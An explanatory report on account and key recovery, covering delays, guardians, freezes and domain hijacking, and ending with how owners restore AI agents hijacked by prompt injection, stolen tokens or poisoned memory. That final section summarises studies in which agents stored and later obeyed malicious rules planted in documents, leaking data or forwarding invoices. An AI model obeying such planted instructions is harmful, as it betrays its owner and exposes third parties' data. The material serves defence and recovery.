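KELP hides the claim at first because blockchain transactions are visible before they become final. If the first message named the address, an onlooker could guess that its owner had lost the key and get a rival claim recorded first. The hash hides the address until the second stage, when a rival claim would fail because the claim with the earlier commitment wins. The random number stops the onlooker from hashing every known address until one matches.

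Someone could still commit to thousands of addresses in advance and wait for their owners to reveal a loss. KELP makes this expensive by having each commitment expire unless the claimant reveals it in time. With a $100 deposit and a two-day limit, keeping a commitment open against a single address would cost about $18,000 a year.

Owners who still have their key can also bluff by claiming their own addresses. If an attacker responds with an earlier commitment, the attacker loses both deposits to the owner.

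The first deposit can't depend on how much money the address holds, because its size would help onlookers guess which address it was. The second one can, and the KELP paper suggests 10 percent of the balance as an example. For an address with $50,000, the deposits would be $100 and $5,000. A false claim is then worth making only if the chance that nobody challenges it is greater than

5,100 / (50,000 + 5,100) = 9.3 percent

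This leaves out the cost of tying up the deposit. The rule would discourage claims on addresses picked at random, but not claims on an address that has been inactive for ten years and whose owner may be dead. The rule is also hard on genuine owners, who have to find $5,100 elsewhere just after losing access to their savings.

With KELP, someone who uses their address often can need to do very little monitoring, because a blockchain can treat any ordinary payment from it as a challenge to a claim. Someone who leaves their savings untouched has to watch for claims or use software that does. The waiting period of months or years is meant for these people and for those who store their keys somewhere hard to reach.

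Like the design by Orsini and others, KELP fails if an attacker knows about the loss first. Someone who destroys the owner's only copy of the key can file a claim that the owner can't challenge. The suggested remedy is a second key, called a "dead man's key", that can challenge claims but not spend money. The owner can give copies to several people, since none of them could use it to steal, though any of them could later block the owner's own claim.

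### Removing a key holder who doesn't answer

Some wallets have several owners and require every owner's key for a payment. This protects each owner from the others, but a single lost key freezes the money permanently. In *Paralysis Proofs* (2019), Zhang, Daian and colleagues propose a way to remove an owner who no longer responds.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share a Bitcoin wallet, and Bob and Carol think Alice has lost her key. They ask a program to prepare two transactions:

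1. The first sets aside a tiny amount of bitcoin that Alice can spend with her own key. Spending it is her "life signal".
2. The second moves the shared money to a wallet that needs only Bob's and Carol's keys. To be valid, it must also spend the same tiny amount, which it can do only after a delay.

In the example, the delay is 144 blocks (the batches in which Bitcoin records transactions), or about a day. If Alice spends the tiny amount first, the second transaction can never go through and she remains an owner. Otherwise, Bob and Carol can submit it and remove her.

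The program runs in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The operator can still feed the enclave a false time or an outdated copy of the blockchain, so the design does not rely on the operator for either. The Bitcoin network measures the delay, and a transaction based on a false copy does not work on the real blockchain. On Ethereum, an ordinary smart contract can do the same job without an enclave.

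A false claim under KELP can give a stranger the whole balance, while one under Paralysis Proofs gives outsiders nothing, because Bob and Carol must still agree on every payment. Bob and Carol could agree to keep Alice's share. Zhang and colleagues accept that risk because, if Alice really has lost her key, nobody would otherwise ever get the money.

Removing someone can also reduce the rights of the people who remain. In a four-person wallet that requires a majority, three must agree. If one disappears and the rule becomes a majority of the remaining three, two of them can overrule the third. Zhang and colleagues' formal rules forbid that change, which is unnecessary because the three can still make payments if they all agree.

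Bob and Carol can't remove Alice as long as she answers every challenge in time. But a false challenge costs them very little, so they could issue one every day until she misses one. If she had a 99 percent chance of answering each challenge, she would have less than a 3 percent chance of answering them all for a year.

A longer delay would help if the owner were in hospital or out of reach, and so would software that answered for her. But the software could keep answering after she died, leaving the money frozen. KELP's large deposit discourages repeated false claims, and a similar deposit might do the same here.

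### Delays a company can change

Google can make a hold shorter or longer according to risk, but nobody can adjust a delay written into a smart contract that way. The Safe Foundation notes that each of Candide's recovery contracts has a fixed delay, so a wallet owner who wants a different delay has to use a different contract. Argent also makes owners wait 36 hours to add a guardian, and nobody can skip the wait, according to Argent's *How to add a guardian*.

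Argent also runs a delay itself. A user who has a backup of the wallet's encrypted key can recover the wallet without guardians, but needs a second key that Argent stores. The company releases this second key after 48 hours unless the user cancels. In principle, Argent's staff could release it after an hour or hold it for a month.

A caller like the one in the Clorox case could not talk a support agent into skipping a delay that the agent has no power to change, and a dishonest employee could not skip it either. But an owner who needs to pay rent tomorrow cannot get the money early. The family of an owner in intensive care cannot get more time either, although a company that controlled the delay could extend it if they proved the emergency.

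A fixed delay also makes a claim approved by all five guardians wait as long as one approved by the bare minimum, even though the first is much less likely to be false. Code can set different delays for different groups, as the Polkadot program does, but the owner has to choose them in advance.

Some wallets use code only to enforce the delay and rely on a company to verify the claimant's identity. Argent's default guardian is an automated service that checks the owner's email and phone number. In Cometh's *Social recovery*, the company acts as the guardian, with a 24-hour delay by default. If an intruder controls the owner's mailbox and phone number, a guardian like Argent's offers little more protection than an ordinary password reset, and the owner has only a day or two to object.

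### Contacts who forget, fall out or give in

People choose trusted contacts long before they need them, and friendships change in the meantime. Schechter and colleagues suggested giving hints to account owners who forget whom they chose, but the hints would also help an impostor. Telling the contacts about one another would let one of them remind the owner of the rest, but it would also make it easier for them to collude.

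Reaching enough people can be slow even when the owner remembers who they are. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe a field study in which 18 people each gave pieces of a secret to five confidants and later had to collect at least three. The method was practical, but collecting the pieces could take days or weeks. Waiting for confidants may therefore take longer than waiting out Argent's time lock.

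A former partner can be a dangerous contact. At Apple, a single contact can provide the code, and someone who lived with the owner may also know the information Apple asks for first. Anyone leaving a relationship should remove the former partner from their recovery contacts on every account, but may forget to in a crisis. Requiring two or three contacts helps, as long as they aren't all the former partner's relatives.

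A contact may also give in to threats. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that only 8 of the 77 designs they reviewed mentioned coercion, and few analysed it formally. If the contact can warn the owner afterwards, a time lock gives the owner a chance to cancel, unless the attacker is threatening the owner too.

Attackers can more easily threaten or bribe contacts whose identities they know. Guardians' addresses are normally visible on the blockchain, so Candide recommends that each guardian use an address with no history. This also makes it harder for dishonest guardians to find one another. Some newer designs use cryptography to hide the list of guardians until a recovery begins.

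### Hiding contacts in an address book

*Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* (Mishra, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for recovering the key to an encrypted store of files or passwords. Apollo is designed to solve the problems of memory and privacy together. It uses secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while fewer reveal nothing.

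The owner chooses some contacts as trustees, and Apollo sends pieces of the key to their phones. It sends everyone else in the owner's address book random data that looks the same. Nobody can tell who is a trustee, so an attacker does not know whom to target and no friend feels left out.

After losing a phone, the owner gets back in touch with people as they normally would. Each time, the new phone collects that person's data and tries to rebuild the key. The owner does not have to remember who the trustees are, or even that the encrypted store exists.

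Mishra and colleagues give an example in which an owner has 150 contacts, 20 of whom are trustees, and needs 10 trustees for recovery. An owner who remembers every trustee has to contact 10 people. One who remembers 40 percent of them has to contact about 30, and one who remembers none has to contact about 71.

The new phone can't distinguish real pieces from random data either, so it has to try many combinations. Apollo shortens the search by splitting the key into several parts, all of them necessary, and then dividing each part into pieces, only a few of which are needed to restore it. With data from 30 people, the search took 0.12 seconds. It would have taken more than 25 hours if Apollo had split the key only once.

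Mishra and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can compromise half of the contacts would succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the example above, because an attacker with data from 75 of the 150 contacts would have more than the forgetful owner needs. Mishra and colleagues probably assume that someone would notice the attack before it reached that many contacts.

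Apollo works best as part of a phone's operating system, so that everyone's phone holds such data whether or not they use the feature. It also relies on each contact to recognise the owner before handing over the data, and many trustees failed to do this over the phone in 2009. Apollo has no waiting period, so an attacker who has collected enough pieces can rebuild the key at once, and the owner has no pending claim to cancel.

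## Freezing quickly and handing over slowly

Most of the systems described so far leave an intruder who already has the account free to use it while the owner's claim is pending. A provider could instead freeze the account first and decide later who owns it. To do that, it has to separate three operations:

- A freeze suspends some or all of what an account (or an AI agent) can do, without giving control to anyone new.
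- A handover gives one claimant exclusive control, which means ending everyone else's sessions and cancelling their passwords and recovery factors.
- A rollback undoes what an intruder changed, deleted or added.

People often call all three "recovery". ICANN SSAC's *Domain Name Hijacking* (2005), a report by the security committee of the body that coordinates internet domain names, does so in its account of the hijacking of panix.com. Panix, a New York internet provider, used that name for its customers' email. In January 2005 someone moved the name, without Panix's consent, from Dotster, the registrar that managed it, to another registrar, Melbourne IT. The request came through a reseller called Fibranet. The name's settings then changed, so mail for panix.com went to the wrong server.

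Fibranet suspected credit card fraud and locked the domain name. This freeze stopped the hijacker from changing anything else, but it also kept the false settings in place. Panix noticed the problem at about 1 a.m. on a Saturday and could not reach anyone at Melbourne IT until about 5 p.m. Melbourne IT rolled the settings back at about 5:30 p.m. on Sunday. The formal transfer back to Dotster began early on Monday.

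The freeze alone therefore left thousands of customers without normal service for more than 40 hours. The committee suggested restoring the previous settings first, then locking the name while the registrars examined the dispute. CircleID's *Hijacking of Panix.com*, a blog post from the time, also called for rolling back the change immediately while the parties sorted out who owned the name.

### Why a freeze needs less proof

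The argument for freezing quickly has three premises:

1. A provider can usually undo a mistaken freeze at modest cost, because everything in the account is still there.
2. It often cannot undo a mistaken handover, because the new holder may already have copied the mail or used the mailbox to enter other accounts.
3. Damage grows while an intruder is active.

If all three are true, a provider should freeze an account on weak evidence and hand it over only on strong evidence.

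Some invented costs show how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose a day's freeze costs an owner $50 if nobody was attacking the account, while an intruder who stays active for that day does $1,000 of damage. If q is the chance that a report of a hijacking is genuine, a freeze is worthwhile when

q × $1,000 > (1 − q) × $50

which is true if q is above about 5 percent. For the handover, take the earlier figures of $5,000 for a takeover and $2 for each hour an owner waits. If one more day of checking would settle who the owner is, the provider should hand over the account immediately only when

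q × $48 > (1 − q) × $5,000

which requires q to be above 99 percent. A report with a 10 percent chance of being genuine would justify a freeze but come nowhere near justifying a handover.

### When an intruder holds the account

At Apple or Google, an intruder who blocks the owner's claim can keep using the account. If the provider froze the account first, neither side could send mail or change the recovery number until the provider had decided between them, so an intruder would gain much less by stalling.

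A freeze gives the provider time to work out who owns the account by looking for evidence older than the dispute, such as a laptop that someone had used with the account for a year before the password changed. If nobody can produce such evidence, the provider has to keep the account frozen or return it to whoever held it last, who may be the intruder. A permanent freeze may be enough for an intruder who only wants to hurt the owner.

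### Freezing as an attack

The premise that a mistaken freeze does little harm is the weakest of the three, because someone can file a false report on purpose to shut the owner out. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, describes attackers deliberately triggering account lockouts and rates the likelihood of these attacks as high.

At many workplaces, anyone can already freeze an account without proof by entering several wrong passwords. In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues (2019) looked for sign-in pages that outsiders could use this way at the Fortune 1000 companies and 1,066 US universities. They found at least one at 765 of the companies (77 percent) and 616 of the universities (58 percent). All the pages led to Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts, so a lock triggered through an email page could also shut the employee out of other services.

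The researchers identified these pages from public internet records and did not try to lock anyone out through them, so some organisations may have had defences that outsiders could not see. They tested the attack at one multinational company, with its permission. Sending about 200 wrong passwords a minute kept a test account locked and took only 13 kilobytes of traffic a second. In a separate test on the company's messaging service, ten wrong passwords typed by hand were enough.

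A second factor does not stop an attacker from locking an account by entering wrong passwords, because the system asks for it only after a correct password. Liu and colleagues proposed counting failed attempts separately for different kinds of sign-in. An attacker who used up the attempts on the public page would not lock out an employee signing in from the office, or from a home router that had stored a token after an earlier successful sign-in. An employee elsewhere could add a secret code to the username. In tests of both the router and the code, a valid token worked all 20 times and an invalid one failed all 20 times. But their attacker guessed at random, and one of the codes they suggested was the employee's badge number, which a hostile colleague might know.

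A 2021 attack on WhatsApp exploited a freeze meant for people who had lost their phones. The researchers Luis Márquez Carpintero and Ernesto Canales Pereña found the attack, which combined two unrelated WhatsApp processes, according to WeLiveSecurity (2021). The attacker first entered the victim's number on a new phone and kept trying to sign in until WhatsApp imposed a 12-hour suspension (SiliconANGLE, *WhatsApp flaw allows an attacker to suspend an account*, 2021). The attacker then emailed WhatsApp support, claimed that the phone was lost or stolen, and asked it to deactivate the account.

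WhatsApp did not collect email addresses at sign-up, so it had nothing to compare the sender's address with. Tom's Guide's *WhatsApp flaw could let anyone lock your account* reported that an automated process then suspended the account, and that repeating the attack could make the lock semi-permanent. Tom's Guide knew of no real attacks. The attack took about 36 hours and worked even against users with two-factor authentication, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp ‘flaw’ lets anyone lock you out of the app* (2021). BGR's *WhatsApp Hackers Can Lock You Out Of Your Account* reported that WhatsApp would not confirm that it planned a fix.

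WhatsApp had a reason to ask for so little proof, since someone whose phone has just been stolen can't enter a code sent to it. But asking for so little also increases the share of false reports. Given the figures above, freezing on an unverified report does more harm than good once false reports outnumber genuine ones by more than 20 to 1, and an attacker with a simple program could send that many in a minute.

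### When a freeze does lasting harm

Freezing an account because of an honest mistake can still be expensive. Suppose a provider freezes a payroll account on Thursday evening and lifts the freeze on Monday. The account is intact, but 40 employees were not paid on Friday and some have missed their rent. If a day's freeze costs $20,000 instead of $50, a report needs a 95 percent chance of being genuine to justify a freeze, which is close to the standard for a handover.

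A frozen mailbox could also keep a patient from learning that a hospital had moved an operation to the next day. The provider may know that an account belongs to a business, but it is unlikely to know that a clinic sends appointment notices to a personal mailbox. As at Panix, many of the people harmed may have no part in the dispute.

### Limiting what a false freeze can do

A partial freeze would reduce these harms. The provider could block outgoing messages, changes to settings, bulk downloads and permanent deletion, but let mail arrive and let anyone already signed in read it. The patient would then see the hospital's message. A payroll service could keep paying the same wages to the same bank accounts as last month and block only new payees and larger amounts.

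Domain names already have a partial freeze. Under ICANN's *Transfer Policy*, a registrar must refuse to transfer a name to another registrar while certain disputes about it are pending. The website and email keep working in the meantime.

If a mailbox stays readable during a freeze, an intruder can read it too. For a journalist with confidential sources, that may be the worst part of the hijacking. An intruder could also open password-reset messages from other companies, so the provider would need to hold those back until the freeze ends. Owners could decide in advance whether a freeze should block reading, since a patient and a journalist would choose differently.

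A freeze could also expire after, say, 24 hours unless the person who reported the hijacking supplied more proof. This limits the harm from one false report, but not from a series of them. Microsoft's recommended lock, as Liu and colleagues describe it, lasts 15 minutes after ten wrong passwords, so an attacker could keep an account locked almost continuously with about 960 wrong passwords a day. A time limit on a freeze is therefore useful only if each renewal requires more proof than the last.

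There is little evidence on how well temporary freezes prevent theft. ICANN's policy can block a domain name from moving to another registrar for 60 days after the owner's name, organisation or email address changes. ICANN's *Transfer Policy Review Final Report* (2025) recommends dropping this lock because it frustrated owners and had "not demonstrably prevented domain hijacking". That could mean the lock didn't work, or that nobody had measured it. The report also recommends a compulsory 30-day lock after a name moves between registrars, to stop a thief moving it several times in quick succession. The council that makes policy for these names accepted the recommendations in March 2025 (Murphy, 2025, *ICANN to kill off 60-day domain transfer lock*), and they then went to public comment before a decision by ICANN's board.

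Penalties for repeated false reports would discourage people the provider can identify. They would not have stopped the WhatsApp attacker, who needed only a new email address each time. If the provider instead limited reports per account, a harasser could use up the owner's allowance just before hijacking the account. A deposit like KELP's would deter false reports but again be hard on owners short of money.

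A better defence is a freeze code that the owner sets up in advance and that can only freeze the account. An owner who loses it can still ask for a freeze in another way, and anyone else who finds it can freeze the account but can't get in. A lost or leaked recovery key can do much more harm. Many owners would still forget where they had put the freeze code, as Tuta's users did with their recovery codes. An intruder might also replace it, so the old code should keep working for a few weeks after any change.

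### Emergency procedures for domain names

After the Panix hijacking, ICANN introduced an emergency procedure. Every registrar must now have a contact whom other registrars can reach urgently about a disputed transfer, such as a reported hijacking, and someone with authority to investigate must reply within 4 hours. If nobody does, the original registrar can use that failure to have the transfer undone within five days. In an ordinary transfer, by contrast, five days without a response from the registrar counts as approval, and the transfer goes through.

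*Initial Report on IRTP Part B PDP* (Konings, 2010) describes a much faster procedure proposed by an ICANN working group. The former owner would declare that the transfer was unauthorised and accept liability if the claim was wrong. Once the original registrar had checked the former owner's identity, the company running the central register would have up to 48 hours to return the name. The new holder would hear about it only afterwards. The group wanted the new holder to be able to challenge the decision, but could not agree how.

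The proposal failed. ICANN's *Intro to TEAC, TDRP, and History of EDRP* (2023) lists the objections, including uncertainty for buyers, the risk of substantial abuse and the lack of effective penalties. A dishonest seller could have taken a buyer's money and then declared the name stolen. Registrars could have blocked people who made repeated claims, but a dishonest seller might have needed only one successful claim.

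The proposal combined a rollback with a handover and required only one side's account of events. A quick lock on further transfers would have kept a stolen name recoverable without taking it from an honest buyer. Restoring the old settings is harder to justify when the dispute is about a sale, because it could take the buyer's website offline. At Panix, both registrars agreed on who the owner was, so the rollback was safe.

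Without the faster procedure, an owner whose registrar won't help has few options. Only a registrar can file a formal transfer dispute, ICANN's compliance staff can't reverse a transfer, and going to court can be prohibitively expensive. ICANN's *Transfer Policy Review PDP WG Final Report* (2025) says owners still need a remedy between these extremes and recommends studying one. It also recommends giving emergency contacts 24 hours to reply instead of 4, to reduce the burden on registrars. Waiting the full 24 hours for a reply would have taken up more than half the time Panix was without its settings.

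### From the report to the rollback

In an invented example, an intruder changes a mailbox's password and recovery phone number on Sunday night and sets up a rule that forwards the owner's mail. The owner finds out on Monday morning.

| Time | What the provider does | Proof required from the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 9:00 | Blocks sending, setting changes, bulk downloads and permanent deletion for 24 hours | The freeze code, or a code sent to the phone number on file before Sunday |
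| Monday, 9:05 | Pauses the new forwarding rule and notifies every old and new address, phone and device | Nothing more |
| By Tuesday, 9:00 | Extends the freeze to a week | One other recovery factor from before Sunday, such as a saved backup code |
| Wednesday, 9:05 | Hands over the account, ends all other sessions and removes the new phone number | Two different kinds of evidence from before Sunday, with no equally strong claim from anyone else |
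| Wednesday, 9:30 | Restores deleted mail and reverses the intruder's other changes | Nothing more |

The provider pauses the forwarding rule before it knows who the owner is, so the freeze doesn't preserve the intruder's settings the way the freeze at Panix did. If the rule turns out to be the owner's, the provider can switch it back on and forward the mail that arrived in the meantime.

Suppose the intruder objects on Monday afternoon, using the new password and a code sent to the new phone number. The password and number were both added on Sunday, so they show only that this person controlled the account after the disputed changes. The owner has a backup code saved two years ago and a laptop linked to the account long before Sunday. To compare the two claims, the provider needs a record of when each recovery factor was added, and the intruder must not be able to edit it.

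The handover happens 48 hours after the notices go out. If the person who reported the hijacking is the impostor, this delay protects a real owner who has been away for a day. An owner with only one old recovery factor would get the longer freeze but would then need a manual review. The same applies to an owner whose phone and laptop had both been stolen, because the thief could show the same evidence.

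The provider should keep a copy of everything it reverses for at least a month, in case it has chosen the wrong person. Google's experience with restoring deleted mail suggests that rollback can also make deletion less attractive to hijackers. Some rollbacks take time to reach everyone. ICANN SSAC describes how a hijacker redirected the website of Hushmail, a secure email company, in 2005. Most customers could reach the correct site within 16 hours, but some had trouble for another 72 because other computers had stored the false settings.

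Now suppose a former partner who once saw the freeze code falsely reports a hijacking out of spite. The owner gets the notice and can still read mail but can't send any. Lifting the freeze early should require the same proof as a handover, because otherwise an intruder could lift a genuine freeze. An owner who can't provide that proof has to wait until Tuesday morning. If the provider accepts the same code only once every 30 days, the former partner can block outgoing mail at most about 3 percent of the time, and the owner can prevent further freezes by choosing a new code.

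## Returning a hijacked AI agent to its owner's control

An AI agent that sorts a mailbox or answers customers usually has its own access to several services and a memory that it keeps between tasks. An outsider can therefore take control of it without signing in as its owner. How the owner regains control depends on what the outsider has taken.

### Three kinds of hijacking

In a prompt injection, the agent reads an email, web page or document containing text that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The owner can still sign in, change the agent's settings and switch it off.

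An intruder may instead steal the keys or access grants that the agent uses at other services. A common grant is an OAuth token, which lets one service act at another without the account's password. The thief can use the token from any computer while the agent keeps working normally.

In an account takeover, the intruder gets into the owner's account with the company that runs the agent. The intruder can then rewrite the agent's instructions, connect it to new services and lock the owner out.

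| | Prompt injection | Stolen keys | Account takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the outsider controls | Some of the agent's actions | Whatever the keys open | The agent's settings, and often its memory and connections |
| Whether the owner can switch the agent off | Yes | Yes, but the thief can still use the keys | Perhaps not |
| Most urgent step | Stop the agent | Revoke the keys | Get the provider to freeze the agent |
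| Whether a waiting period helps | No | No | Yes, before the handover |

A recovery waiting period clearly makes sense only for an account takeover, the one case where the provider is unsure who the owner is. In the other two cases the owner can simply sign in, and a wait would give the outsider more time. But a prompt injection could lead to an account takeover, because an agent that reads the owner's mail can also read password-reset codes.

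### The order of restoration

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an order for dealing with a compromised agent. Simplified for an ordinary owner, it looks like this:

1. Stop the agent, including its scheduled tasks and automatic forwarding, and cut off its internet access.
2. Revoke its keys and access grants at every connected service.
3. Save the logs where the agent can't change them.
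4. Inspect everything that can shape its behaviour, including stored memory, standing instructions, add-ons and scheduled tasks.
5. Restore these from a copy known to be good.
6. Issue new keys, test the agent, and return its permissions a few at a time.

The proposed order is based on reasoning, and no experiment described here tested the whole sequence. Stopping the agent and revoking its keys come first because they work even if nobody yet knows how the attack happened or where the malicious instruction is. Saving the logs comes before the rollback because restoring an old copy could overwrite the record of what the agent sent and to whom.

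The proposal also warns against checking only the AI model, because someone may have altered the instructions or memory around it without changing the model itself. At least one backup should be offline or otherwise out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete files might delete the backups too.

Official guidance supports restarting a hijacked agent with fewer permissions. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint advice on AI agents from six cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reported that the agencies warn organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access and tell them to start with low-risk tasks. The agencies also ask organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted by TinyFish). According to *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, the agencies think ordinary identity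 management and incident response still apply to agents.

This is expert judgement about deploying agents, but it also applies well to recovering them. An owner who restarts an agent after a hijacking has even less reason to trust it than when they first installed it.

### Why a new password does not clean the memory

A password controls who can sign in, but it has no effect on an instruction already in the agent's memory. The agent may retrieve that instruction during its next task, whoever is signed in.

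Correcting the agent in conversation may not help either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a relapse in which a user tells the agent to stop following a malicious rule but leaves the rule in storage. The agent then retrieves the rule during a later task and follows it again. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that false records of past successes kept influencing an agent until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory.

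In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) measured how long such rules last in two popular agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code. They ran both with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results don't show how Anthropic's own models would behave in Claude Code. They hid rules in 360 documents and images that otherwise contained harmless quiz questions. One rule told the agent to invite an outsider to every new calendar event.

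OpenClaw stored the rule in 73.7 percent of cases and Claude Code in 66.9 percent. Once the rule was in memory, an ordinary request in a new session led OpenClaw to disclose private information 55.5 percent of the time, and Claude Code did so 81.7 percent of the time. Five harmless tasks between storing the rule and making the request made little difference to the calendar rule, but an email rule's success rate in OpenClaw fell from 36.7 to 10 percent.

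Huang and colleagues then added a safety reminder before and after each user request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside documents without the user's confirmation, and to ask before disclosing anything because of a stored rule. With PDF files, the reminder cut the share of calendar rules that Claude Code stored from 83.3 to 6.7 percent. But it did not help once a rule was already in memory. Claude Code still followed the rule 96.7 percent of the time, the same rate as without the reminder.

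In other experiments, the success of memory attacks depended heavily on the model and the task. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models with documents designed to plant false memories about the user. When the false memory was meant to change the agent's later actions, GPT-5.4 stored it in 97 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 percent. The whole attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of cases if the later task was related to the false memory, and in at most 5 percent if it wasn't. An owner who tests a suspect agent with a few unrelated requests could easily miss a planted memory.

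### Copies that outlast the original

Deleting the first malicious entry may not be enough, because an agent writes new memories about what it has done. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by giving agents sequences of up to 35 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and putting malicious text into one result during the first task.

The simplest attacks affected 8 to 21 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and attacks tuned to each system affected 9 to 46 percent. In 37 to 63 percent of the later tasks where the agent retrieved malicious text from a tuned attack, at least some of that text came from entries written or changed after the original infection. Deleting only the original entry would have left those later entries in place.

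The attack was weaker when the agents started with about 50 harmless conversations in memory. The malicious text then affected at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none with one of the memory systems. An agent that someone has used for a year may therefore be harder to hijack this way than a new one, but its owner has far more entries to inspect.

Some agents' memories keep only the most recent text, so a malicious instruction should eventually drop out. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed an instruction that made the agent keep renewing it. With the two models they tested, it was still there after 20 unrelated tasks, while ordinary injected instructions had disappeared. The attack's success fell from about 77 percent to 15 percent or less in systems that summarised past sessions instead of storing them in full, but that is still too high for an owner to rely on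 summaries to clean the memory.

### Deleting entries or rolling back

The owner can ask the agent to clean its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in 84.2 percent of cases. The researchers then asked the agent to repair its memory, without naming the bad entry.

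Agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3 percent of the contaminated cases, but in only 56.1 percent did they also keep every required good memory. The full-repair rate ranged from 21 to 93 percent across combinations of memory system, model and program. A-MEM with GPT-5.5 reached 93 percent in the program OpenClaw but only 24 percent in another, Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination and used an AI judge, which agreed with human reviewers about 91 percent of the time. Small differences between combinations may therefore mean little, but the 69-point gap between OpenClaw and Hermes is unlikely to be due to chance.

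A scanner that looks for suspicious text did even worse in a test by the developers of *memorywire* (2026), a format for recording what agents do with their memory. They planted 30 malicious entries and scored each repair method with this formula:

score = harmonic mean(share of bad entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to reappearance

A method that removes 90 percent of the bad entries and keeps 80 percent of the useful memory scores 0.85 if none of the removed entries reappear. The score falls to 0.42 if its resistance to reappearance is only 0.5. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. The scanner scored 0.036 because it looked for typical attack wording and leaked secrets, while the planted entries read like plausible facts.

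Rolling back to an earlier copy and tracing each entry to its source worked best. The same developers built the format and the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But it makes sense that knowing where an entry came from is more useful than judging its wording, because "Send invoices to the new accountant" may be a real instruction or a planted one, and you can only tell which by checking its source.

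To roll back an agent's memory, the owner has to know when the contamination began. If the agent keeps seven nightly copies and someone planted the instruction ten days ago, all seven contain it. The owner then has to trace entries to their sources or rebuild the memory from scratch. Even when a clean copy exists, restoring only the main store can leave contamination behind. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that old summaries, search indexes and copies elsewhere can bring it back after an apparent cleanup.

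### An email assistant hijacked by one message

In this invented example, a small company's assistant can read and send mail, edit the calendar and open stored files.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 9:00 | A message with hidden instructions arrives. The assistant reads it and stores a rule to send every invoice to an outside address. |
| 9:01 | The assistant starts forwarding old invoices, one every five seconds. |
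| 9:12 | The owner notices the address in the sent folder and pauses the assistant. It has forwarded 132 invoices. |
| 9:14 | The owner revokes its access to the mailbox, calendar and files, using each service's own settings page. |
| 9:20 | The owner saves the logs and a copy of the contaminated memory. |
| 9:40 | The owner finds the rule, a summary that repeats it, and a task scheduled for 18:00 that would forward the day's new invoices. |
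| 10:10 | The owner restores the memory, instructions and schedule from a copy made at 2:00, and moves the malicious message out of the assistant's reach. |
| 10:30 | The owner connects the restored assistant to a test mailbox of made-up invoices. |
| 11:00 | The assistant returns to work with new keys. It can read mail and write drafts, but cannot send anything. |
| 14:00 | The owner warns the customers named in the 132 invoices. |

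The owner never lost the ability to sign in, so the provider had no reason to question the order to pause. If the provider had imposed a 24-hour wait, the assistant could have forwarded another 17,280 invoices.

If the owner had only changed the mailbox password at 9:12, the forwarding might have continued, because an access grant can remain valid after a password change. Even if the change had cut the assistant off, the rule would still have been in its memory when the owner reconnected it. If the owner had deleted the rule but missed the scheduled task, the task would have restarted the leak at 18:00. And if the message had stayed in the inbox, the assistant could have read it and stored the rule again.

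The rollback erases seven hours of the assistant's memory, most of them overnight. It can't bring back the invoices, so the owner still has to warn customers that they may soon receive convincing fake payment requests.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, had to shut it down and bring it back in stages after a theft of access tokens in 2025. Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the theft. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the company's account of the shutdown and return.

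| 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March to June | An intruder gets into Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code, and later reaches Drift's cloud systems and takes its customers' tokens. |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to copy data from customers' systems at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens. |
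| 28 August | Google reports that the theft also affected other connected services. Salesforce disconnects all of Salesloft's products. |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline. |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's main product, but not Drift. |
| 16 September | Drift returns with its chat and reporting functions. Connections to other services follow gradually. |

The thief targeted the systems of hundreds of Salesforce customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Larsen and colleagues believe the thief mainly wanted more credentials, because the thief searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable any passwords found this way, so customers had to search their own records for exposed passwords and change them.

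The first revocation was also too narrow. On 9 August, the intruder had used tokens for another function, Drift Email, to read a small number of Google mailboxes. Google confirmed this only on 28 August, then revoked those tokens and told every Drift customer to treat all connected credentials as stolen. Revoking everything on 20 August would have been safer, though it would have interrupted services before anyone had evidence that they were compromised.

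Salesloft cancelled the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys (long codes that identify a program to a service) had to cancel those keys at each service. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that the intruder might have had access to one of its mailboxes. Elastic disabled Drift, searched the mailbox for credentials and warned the people concerned.

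The intruder deleted the search jobs used to copy the data, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still check what the intruder had looked at.

Drift was offline for 11 days while Salesloft replaced credentials, improved its logging and cut permissions to the minimum each function needed. For Salesloft's main product, staff reconciled data with each customer before turning synchronisation back on, because the two companies' systems had been running separately (Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025)). The security firm Mandiant found no continuing compromise of Drift when it finished its investigation on 30 September. One successful return isn't enough to tell which of these precautions were necessary.

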